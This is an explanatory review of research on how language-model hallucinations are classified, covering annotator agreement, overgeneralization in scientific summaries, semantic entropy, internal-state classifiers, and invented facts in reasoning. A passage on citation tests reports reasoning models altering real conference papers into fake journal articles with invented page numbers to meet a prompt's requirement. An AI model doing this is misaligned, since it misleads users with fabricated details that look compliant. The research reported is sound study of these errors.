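Badave and colleagues suggest that qualified reviewers can legitimately disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or an incorrect inference. One of their examples makes this plausible. An agent ran a test for anomalies in a chiller's water flow, and the test returned nothing, but the final answer stated that the test had detected anomalies. They label this as both a factual and a procedural hallucination. Someone else might say that the agent drew a bad conclusion from an empty result.

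Still, the figures compare one human with a machine, so they don't show how often two humans would disagree. Wording may also have contributed to the disagreement. The paper defines a logical hallucination as reasoning that doesn't follow from its premises, while the judge's prompt describes conclusions that contradict earlier reasoning or known facts. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt's description of the "scope" type (an agent acting outside its role) also differs from the paper's, and agreement on that type was the highest, at 0.656.

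The same pattern appears in work on models that process images as well as text. For *HalluScope* (2026), three annotators checked the labels on 100 examples, which were drawn from a set of 12 types. Pairs of annotators agreed 66% to 76% of the time. They usually agreed that a passage was hallucinated but differed over its type.

Bekhouche and colleagues report much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contains a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad group and 0.80 for the exact type. But their reviewers checked labels that an expert had already assigned, and people are more likely to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one unprompted. The 80.6% agreement that Xu and colleagues report for HAD has a similar weakness, because their annotators judged whether an inserted error matched its intended type instead of choosing from the 11 types themselves.

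Annotators can distinguish hallucinations from other errors very consistently when the distinction depends on something visible in the text, such as hedging. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, two annotators counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the model expressed uncertainty. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models they assessed. Bad inferences are often harder to identify because only the resulting wrong claim appears in the text.

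## Overgeneralization in summaries of scientific research

When the source is available, an overgeneralization is easier to find than a bad inference, because a reader can compare the scope of the summary's claims with the scope of the source's. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) made this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Three of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles.

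Two researchers labelled each original and each summary as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features:

- A generic statement, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense, such as "the drug reduces symptoms" instead of "the drug reduced symptoms".
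- A recommendation, such as advice to offer a therapy when the study only reported that patients benefited from it.

They labelled the other texts "restricted". A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of them, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement was probably this high because a verb's tense and the word "should" are easy to spot.

### From a trial result to a generic claim

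One of the abstracts reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than placebo at improving blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 included the claim that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in the same group.

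Changing "was" to "is" turns the result of one trial into a general fact. Without the doses and the 26 weeks, the claim seems to cover other doses and years of treatment. Replacing "better than placebo" with "effective" removes the comparison. Adding "safe" is a different kind of change, because the abstract's conclusion doesn't mention safety.

The summary still limits the claim to young people with type 2 diabetes, but it doesn't specify how many of them benefit. Generic statements are vague in this way. "Children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children, and output D in the asthma example ("Drug X relieves asthma") has the same ambiguity.

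### Results by model and prompt

Each model received a plain request for a summary. Some also received a request to work step by step or an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion, and the table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
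| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. This range comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalized, which lowers DeepSeek's figure from 46 to 26 and LLaMA's from 93 to 73.

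Anthropic's three Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and none differed significantly from them, but their results varied widely. Claude 2 generalized in 19 summaries, fewer than the abstracts did, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 40, twice as many. ChatGPT-4.5 generalized in 41, one more than Claude 3.7, and Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models that overgeneralized significantly. The evidence that Claude stays close to the originals is therefore stronger for the two earlier versions than for 3.7.

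The accuracy instruction made five of the six models in the table overgeneralize more. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. The instruction also doesn't mention scope, so a model could treat "dulaglutide is effective" as accurate. That might explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it increased overgeneralization.

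The odds of a generalized conclusion also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Users of ordinary chatbot websites usually can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the models' summaries were. The odds of a generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

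The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds. Odds are the number of generalized summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. If 20% of the expert summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were, which is a large difference but less than three times the expert rate.

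### What the study measures

The totals depend heavily on verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the older models by feature. Under every prompt, the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This makes sense because generic statements are in the present tense by definition, so a text that reports all its results in the past tense can't contain one.

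As a result, large and small changes count equally. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralization, like the dulaglutide summary, although it would mislead few readers as much.

The test can also miss a real overgeneralization. If a model changed the asthma finding to "Drug X relieved asthma", the claim would count as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though the trial measured only night-time symptoms. "Drug X reduces night-time symptoms by 18% in adults with mild asthma" would count as generalized, though it keeps the number, the symptom and the patient group.

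Peters and Chin-Yee compare each summary with the original text and don't judge whether a broader claim is justified. A summary that goes beyond its abstract therefore counts against the model even if ten other trials support the broader claim, but the model isn't penalized for repeating an unjustified claim from the abstract. Such repetition could be common, since 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained generalized conclusions, some of which may have been unjustified.

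Other evidence suggests that many abstracts overstate their findings. Isch, Dörr and colleagues (2026) examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which capture a single point in time and usually can't show what caused what. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. A faithful summary of such an abstract would repeat its overclaim.

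The study therefore measures whether summaries are faithful to the scope of the original claims. It doesn't show how many of the broader claims are false, or that any model reasoned badly.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, makes much the same criticism and adds that abstracts are unusually cautious. Readers expect a summary to interpret the findings a little, as a paper's discussion section does, so some of the apparent error may be a difference of genre. This is a fair objection to counting every change of tense as an error, but it doesn't explain the results for full articles. The experts also wrote summaries, and they made the findings useful to doctors without generalizing much more than the articles did. But they were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more.

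### Tests on newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Grawitch later tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalization. Grawitch acknowledges that one article is too little to show that the problem has gone away.

Larger tests on 2026 models measure related changes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks at certainty, which is separate from scope. Changing "Drug X may help adults with mild asthma" to "Drug X helps adults with mild asthma" makes the claim more certain without changing whom it covers. Changing it to "Drug X may help people with asthma" widens the scope but keeps the hedge.

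Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single scientific findings as news. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 49.9% of the findings sound more certain, Claude Opus 4.7 31.7% and GPT-5.4 15.1%. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as more certain, so the newer models don't all err in the same direction. In a separate test on 500 whole abstracts, smaller models from five families made between 11% and 23% of the claims sound more certain, and they increased certainty at least three times as often as they reduced it.

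Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the changes in certainty. Its judgments of single sentences were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are rough estimates.

Isch, Dörr and colleagues tested whether models present associations as causal. They gave 100 articles to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with four prompts. Silicon Canals reports that when the prompt asked for plain language or real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. Asking for caution lowered the average to 5%. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), models sometimes introduced causal claims where the articles had described only associations.

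Restating a correlation as a cause changes more than the scope of a claim. "People who use social media more are more anxious" and "social media causes anxiety" can be about the same people, but the second states a different relation between social media use and anxiety. In the terms used for the asthma outputs, this change is closer to a relation error than to an overgeneralization.

Isch and Jennings (2026) studied "narrative license", their term for language that goes further than the evidence, in summaries of scientific work. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a web page about this research, reports that model summaries often dropped hedges and strengthened causal claims, and could change with the user's attitudes. The page gives no rates for these changes. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, cite the study as evidence that how a user frames a request can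 distort how a model represents research.

The current rate of overgeneralization is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the 2026 figures, which cover certainty and causal language. But those figures show that models released well after the original study still made claims stronger than their sources.

### Are overclaims separate from unverifiable claims?

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) treat overclaims as one of three types of hallucination, alongside unverifiable claims and false citations. They define an overclaim as a claim that overstates scope, exclusivity or certainty. They had 18 models write paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts without giving them any source text.

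Scores for the three types were largely uncorrelated. How assertively a model wrote was almost unrelated to how many of its claims the checkers could verify. This may support treating overclaims as a separate problem, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored only how certain the wording was and how much probability the model gave to its own words, not the scope of the claims. Strong evidence can justify a confident sentence, and "Drug X relieves asthma" can be an overclaim however much probability the model gives it.

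Second, even the two measures of unverifiable claims correlated at only 0.22. This is probably partly because they used different sources to check claims, but if two measures of the same type agree so poorly, low correlations between types don't prove much.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that overclaims differ from unverifiable claims because overclaims are usually too sweeping to check. That may be true of "this discovery changed everything", but a reader can check output D against the trial sentence and find it unsupported.

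### Hallucination, faulty induction or a habit of style

Peters and Chin-Yee call their result "a subtle form of 'hallucination'". The dulaglutide summary is a hallucination if the term covers any claim the source doesn't support, but not necessarily if it covers only false claims. Neither definition explains why the model broadened the claim.

A model may overgeneralize through invalid induction, inferring from a result in some patients that the same holds for patients in general. Alternatively, it may reproduce a style learned from science writing, where broad statements in the present tense are normal, without inferring anything about other patients.

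The best evidence for faulty induction comes from *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and models read generic statements. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three versions, as a generic statement, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They asked 192 lay people, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

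Biomedical researchers rated the generic statements 0.48 points lower than lay people did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than lay people did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Both models also rated the statements as more believable than people did. A model that rates narrow findings as applying to nearly everyone might well overgeneralize them in its summaries.

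However, the ratings don't match the wording the models chose. Peters and colleagues also asked models and people for the best way to report a significant finding of medium size. DeepSeek, which gave the highest ratings for breadth, chose the bare generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in only 2 of 50 responses. ChatGPT-5 chose it in 26 of 50, often with the explanation that it was clear and direct. Among the people who made a choice, 6% picked it and 64% preferred "This study suggests". Peters and colleagues point out that the ratings are ambiguous, because a high score could mean that a sentence sounds broad or that the finding applies broadly.

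Belem and colleagues tested a related idea, that models strengthen claims they already agree with. They asked models how much they agreed with each claim and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so agreement with a claim doesn't explain the changes. This result makes explanations based on a model's beliefs less likely, though it doesn't test induction directly.

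A habit of style fits more of the evidence. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) found that reports of research for the public often change how causal, certain or sensational a finding sounds, and models learn from text of this kind. The models in Isch, Dörr and colleagues' test mostly stopped making causal claims when asked to be cautious, which suggests that they could keep to the weaker wording but didn't do so by default. (They may also have hedged everything, without any better grasp of the evidence.)

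Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that models with extra training on scientific papers wrote more assertively than the models they were built from, while giving lower probabilities to their own words. This would be expected if the training taught a tone of voice. The differences in tone were tiny, though, with one pair scoring 4.77 and 4.82 on a six-point scale.

Copying human style can't be the whole explanation, because the models altered findings more than the human writers they were compared with. The medical experts generalized less, and in Belem and colleagues' data, human-written news changed the certainty of 23.9% of findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the main test. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that later training strengthens the tendency, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. This is plausible, but it would also have to explain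 why Claude models broadened claims much less than the others.

The effects of the remedies don't establish the cause either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 reduced overgeneralization, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest token, which amounts to the same setting, changed certainty more often. Instructions to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate made such changes less common, but increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases. Only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal in number, and even then about 40% of the rewrites changed how certain the finding sounded.

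If overgeneralization comes from a habit of style, definitions of hallucination based on cause have trouble classifying it. Rathkopf's definition excludes errors that a model inherits from its training data. LLaMA 3.3 was given the correct dulaglutide result and introduced the error itself, which suggests hallucination. But it may have inherited the habit that produced the error, and the definition leaves unclear whether such an error counts as inherited.

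## Experiments on whether fabrication and faulty reasoning have different causes

Defining hallucination by its cause works only if errors have different causes and someone can tell which one produced a given error. Most experiments look for these differences by asking a model the same question many times or by examining its internal computations. A few change the input or the computations and check whether the error changes too, which is better evidence about causes.

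### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues built their detector for confabulations (in their sense, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily) on the idea that a model which is guessing will probably guess something else next time. The difficulty is that a model can also give the same answer in different words. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are different strings of text, but a model that alternates between them isn't uncertain about the capital. Their method, semantic entropy, therefore measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

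1. Ask the model the same question several times (they mostly used ten), changing only the random seed.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges the entailment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread across them.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers that fall in a group, and

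> semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

Suppose someone asks a model about the asthma trial without supplying the trial sentence. Five of ten answers give the fall in symptoms as 18%, three as 38% and two as 27%. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if all ten meant the same thing.

If the model wrongly answers "38%" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The method never compares an answer with the facts, so it can't detect an error that the model keeps repeating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

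The grouping rule also affects overgeneralizations. "Drug X relieves asthma" and "Drug X relieves mild asthma" go in separate groups, because the narrower claim doesn't entail the broader one. A model scores above 0 if it switches between them, but 0 if it always writes the broad version. The rule can also cause false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both answers were right, but the method put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

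Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different things. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then measured the entropy of the answers.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler adaptation. It takes 25 fresh responses to the same prompt and labels each one by whether it supports a claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The score is the entropy of these labels. This creates a new problem, because a claim scores 0 when all 25 responses are neutral, just as it does when all 25 support it. If a model invents a second asthma study and none of the fresh responses mention it, the method could miss the invention.

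#### What the scores show

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average. The score is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

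The six models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. Farquhar and colleagues also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. The results therefore don't show what share of errors in ordinary use varies from run to run.

The scores cover every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from them that confabulations, which they attribute to a lack of knowledge, are one of the main categories of error. This goes further than the scores, which suggest only that many wrong answers changed between runs. High entropy is a sign of unstable answers, which can come from poor reasoning as well as guessing. For example, one of their five sets consisted of elementary arithmetic problems, where a model could reach a different answer each time because its calculations are unreliable.

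Errors that a model repeats may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer across many samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detector tested did badly on self-consistent errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal states helped, because different models often repeat different errors.

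### Classifiers trained on internal states

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues looked for signs of error inside language models. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the researchers trained small classifiers to predict from these numbers whether an answer was right. They used four models, versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ten datasets covering facts, common sense, mathematics and other tasks.

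The classifiers worked best on the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". With one version of Mistral, moving from the last token of the response to the answer token raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. (The scale is the same one that Farquhar and colleagues used.)

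Orgad and colleagues then trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but a much simpler method, which used only the probabilities that the model gave to its answer tokens, did about as well in most cases. The scores therefore don't by themselves show that models represent truth in the same way for every task. The classifiers beat this method mainly when the two datasets required similar skills. For example, a classifier trained on one set of factual questions often worked on another, and the same was true within common-sense reasoning.

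This gives some support for separating factual errors from reasoning errors, since the two seem to leave different traces inside a model. However, the experiment compared tasks rather than causes of error. A model can get a mathematics problem wrong because it misremembers a formula, or a trivia question wrong because it combines two facts badly. The datasets also differ in length, wording and form of answer, any of which could stop a classifier from transferring. In one exception, classifiers trained on trivia questions transferred to mathematics, though not the other way round, and Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain why.

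They also sorted errors within a single task. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained classifiers to recognize the pattern of answers from the model's internal state while it wrote only one of them. Questions that drew more than ten different answers were easy to recognize, with scores from 0.84 to 0.90. Questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder to recognize, with scores from 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated errors are therefore hard to identify from the model's internal state as well as from its answers, at least in small models and with this kind of classifier.

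In a last experiment, a classifier picked the best of the 30 answers. On some groups of questions that a model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. (Since the classifier learned from labelled answers, it may rely on signals that the model itself makes no use of.)

### Rewording the question

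Kim and colleagues turned repeated questioning into a taxonomy in October 2026. Their re-elicitation test, which rewords a question and varies the instructions and sampling settings without adding hints, gives each wrong answer one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version gets the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a confident wrong answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, but at least one gets an "I don't know" or a hedged guess.

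Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions, with no documents to consult. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, but about ten were enough for stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8.

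They next tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some act while the model is writing, some check the finished answer, and some bring in outside knowledge. The table gives average results for the methods that use the model's uncertainty, first without and then with an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
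|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no invitation | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected once detected, no invitation | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Corrected once detected, with invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The gap in correction is large, and it appears under both instructions. The evidence on detection is weaker. Without the invitation, the detection methods missed the two kinds of hallucination about equally often. With it, they missed more confabulations, but results varied so much between methods that the averages don't mean much. The methods were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't consider hallucination. A detector can therefore appear effective on a mixed set of errors because it finds the answers in which the model has already expressed doubt.

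#### Is the gap built into the labels?

One objection is that this result is circular, because confabulations are by definition the errors that rewording can't fix, so methods that rely on rewording are bound to fail on them. Kim and colleagues give a good answer. They say that the methods they tested were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that involve no rewording.

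The experiment leaves open whether the labels separate two causes or just easy questions from hard ones. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly on 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama did so on 13%. Asking again would therefore fix some of these errors, but the success rate for a confabulation in the same test is zero. Almost any treatment should work better on questions that the model sometimes gets right. The gap could reflect a difference of degree, with no sharp line between knowledge that a model has and knowledge it lacks.

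Lucky guesses could also create semantic illusions. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and picks at random from ten plausible ones. In ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once, and in 30 attempts a 96% chance. Real answers to paraphrases aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but a single correct answer is still weak evidence that the model knew the answer. Simhi and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring six correct answers out of six.

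The better evidence that confabulations and semantic illusions differ in kind is that different methods work best on each. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that compare several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions, and those that read the model's internal state were best at detecting confabulations. The internal-state methods also detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions. If confabulations were a harder version of the same error, one would expect every kind of method to do worse on them.

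Neither label, however, means "reasoning failure". Kim and colleagues wanted to study whether knowledge is accessible, so they chose questions that a model can answer from memory alone. A bad inference could fall under either label, depending on whether the model repeats it after every rewording.

### Opposite uses of "confabulation"

Confabulations as Kim and colleagues define them persist through every rewording, while Farquhar and colleagues use the term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. The table shows how each group would label a wrong answer, assuming the model never expresses doubt.

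| What happens when the question is repeated or reworded | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers are right and some wrong, with the same wording | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The answers differ, but all are wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wording always gets the same wrong answer, but a new wording gets the right one | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
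| Every version gets the same wrong answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The two groups would agree about the three wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday if the model never gives the right one, but they would disagree about the varying answers on sotorasib.

The two groups differ in the cause they infer as well as in the terms they use. Farquhar and colleagues take answers that vary between right and wrong as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, while Kim and colleagues take the occasional right answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. These answers can't show which explanation is correct, because a model that has weakly learned the right answer would behave much like one that guesses well.

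The clinical meaning of "confabulation", a false account that fills a gap in a patient's memory, supports Kim and colleagues in linking the word to missing knowledge, but it doesn't support the rule that the error must survive rewording. Readers told that a tool "detects confabulations" need to know which group's definition it uses, because a tool that compares repeated answers will miss the case in the last row of the table.

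### Reasoning failures that begin with an invented fact

Some wrong conclusions look like faulty reasoning but follow logically from something the model made up. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) found many of these in graph colouring, a puzzle in which certain pairs of items must have different colours.

A small version shows how this happens. Alice is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Carol, and no one wants to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. Two colours are enough, because Alice and Carol can wear red and Bob can wear blue. If a model wrongly adds that Alice and Carol are friends, it will conclude that two colours aren't enough, which follows from the three friendships even though only two of them are in the puzzle.

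Heyman and Zylberberg tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and o3-mini, on 500 puzzles with eight people or points and four colours. They asked each puzzle five times in two forms, one about friends and shirts and one about numbered points. Error rates ranged from zero for two models on the numbered version to more than 20% for Claude on the solvable puzzles about friends. Nearly all the models erred mainly by declaring a solvable puzzle impossible.

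Where a model's reasoning or explanation was detailed enough, Heyman and Zylberberg searched it for connections that weren't in the prompt and checked whether adding them would make the puzzle impossible. The invented connections would have done so in 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers on the numbered version, and in 15 of Gemini's 16 on the version about friends. For Grok 3 Mini on its low reasoning setting, this was true of only 17 of 143 on the numbered version, so most of its errors must have another cause or involve inventions that the search missed.

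A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so an invented connection could be a justification for a conclusion reached some other way. An earlier study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), makes this a serious possibility. When GPT-4 checked finished colourings for mistakes, it typically picked two unconnected points of the same colour and claimed that they were connected. The invented connection may have served to justify reporting a mistake.

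Heyman and Zylberberg therefore ran a test that needed only the final answers. They had noticed that models most often invented a connection between the last two items, such as George and Heather in a list that runs from Alice to Heather. They built 400 solvable puzzles that lacked this connection and would become impossible if it were added. If the inventions cause the errors, models should wrongly answer "impossible" more often on these puzzles. Almost every model did, even compared with its answers on another 400 puzzles that had as many connections but weren't designed around that pair.

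This is good evidence that the invented connection leads to the wrong conclusion. Someone who marks only the final answer would record a reasoning failure, but someone who reads the working would find a hallucination by almost any outcome definition, since the model misstated its source. Farquhar and colleagues' distinction doesn't clearly classify the error, because the invention favours certain pairs and so isn't arbitrary, but it isn't a faulty inference either.

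It also doesn't fit the idea that models fabricate to fill gaps in their knowledge, because the prompt listed every connection. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse the prompt with their own unfinished reasoning, or may represent the order of items poorly. They didn't test either explanation.

#### When correcting the invention doesn't help

In longer chains of reasoning, a false claim can be harder to separate from the reasoning around it. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied questions about internet technical standards, where they could check every claim against the documents. Some questions contained planted errors.

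In its wrong answers to these questions, the model rejected or corrected about three quarters of the planted errors while reasoning. But it also introduced about five new false claims on average, sometimes to support a premise it had already identified as wrong. The model firmly resisted the planted errors in only 92 of 863 attempts to produce such cases.

Lu and colleagues also found that chains with hallucinations returned to earlier claims about twice as often as chains that led to correct answers. They argue that this reflection strengthens false claims. But harder questions could cause both more errors and more checking, so the figures don't show which came first.

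Their more informative test was to edit the reasoning to correct errors, which reversed the wrong outcome in only 22.5% of cases. If a false claim were the whole cause of the error, correcting it should usually have fixed the answer. Either the later reasoning reintroduced the error, or the written reasoning didn't determine the answer. Fabrication and poor reasoning seem to sustain each other here, whereas in the graph puzzles a fabrication followed by valid logic can explain the result.

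### Reasoning that changes the kind of error

If fabrication and faulty reasoning were separate problems, better reasoning might reduce one without affecting the other. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) found a more complicated effect. The study asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each to name ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was difficult because researchers in these areas publish mostly at conferences. The models had no search tool, and the prompt required them to fill in every citation field, including the volume and page numbers.

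Niimi ran each model with reasoning on and off (or set to its minimum, for Gemini), and sorted the unsatisfactory references into three classes. A violation is a real conference paper or preprint that the model correctly identified as such. A distortion is a real paper with details altered to make it look like a journal article. For example, one model attributed a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and invented the volume and page numbers. A fabrication is a paper that doesn't exist.

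| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Reasoning greatly reduced violations in both models and roughly doubled distortions. Fabrications doubled for Gemini. They also rose for GPT-5.2, from 20 references to 27, but that increase is small enough to be due to chance.

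Niimi describes this as trading honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect. That description is only partly true of GPT-5.2 and suits Gemini better. GPT-5.2's violations fell by about 62 percentage points, while its distortions and fabrications together rose by about 9, so most of the violations must have given way to real journal articles. The number of its references with fully accurate details also rose, from 140 to 166, while Gemini's fell from 158 to 123.

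Whether reasoning reduced hallucination depends on the definition. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 88% to 35% if hallucination includes conflict with the user's instructions, but rose from 13% to 22% if it includes only false references. Gemini's rates moved in the same directions.

The distortions also pose a problem for a definition based on cause. They contain invented details, but they appeared more often when the model reasoned about a requirement that it couldn't easily meet. Niimi thinks the models had memorized the correct details of such well-known papers and changed them to meet the requirement. That is plausible for the NeurIPS paper, which is highly cited, but Niimi didn't ask the models for the correct details separately or examine their reasoning. The prompt also didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have given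 that answer when they ran out of journal articles.

### False answers that come from generalization

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from failures of generalization. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied false answers that look like simple factual mistakes but seem to come from generalization.

They put an irrelevant sentence before a factual prompt and compared the model's answers with and without it. One prompt asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, and the model completed it with "French". When a sentence stating that Honda makes the Honda Civic came before the prompt, the model answered "Japanese".

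Cheng and colleagues explain that the model combines two pieces of information. The prompt calls for a language, and Honda is associated with Japan, so the model answers "Japanese". The same sentence about a car pushed answers towards "Japan" when the prompt called for a place. The model has learned a real regularity, that countries have languages, but applies it to the wrong thing.

To test this, the researchers took 500 possible answers that had entered a model's top three only after the irrelevant sentence was added. Of these, 71% were of the right class and also used an identifiable feature of the irrelevant sentence. The researchers had selected these 500 answers because the sentence influenced them, and not all were the model's first choice, so the result doesn't mean that generalization causes 71% of hallucinations.

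The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In Llama 3, the middle layers first favoured the general word "languages" and only later a particular language. Information from the irrelevant sentence and information from the question reached the answer by partly separate routes. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which the model had based its answer on the irrelevant sentence, and blocked that sentence's route at two layers. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. Blocking two layers at random changed the probabilities much less. The experiment shows that the irrelevant sentence was a cause of the original answers, though the new answers weren't necessarily right.

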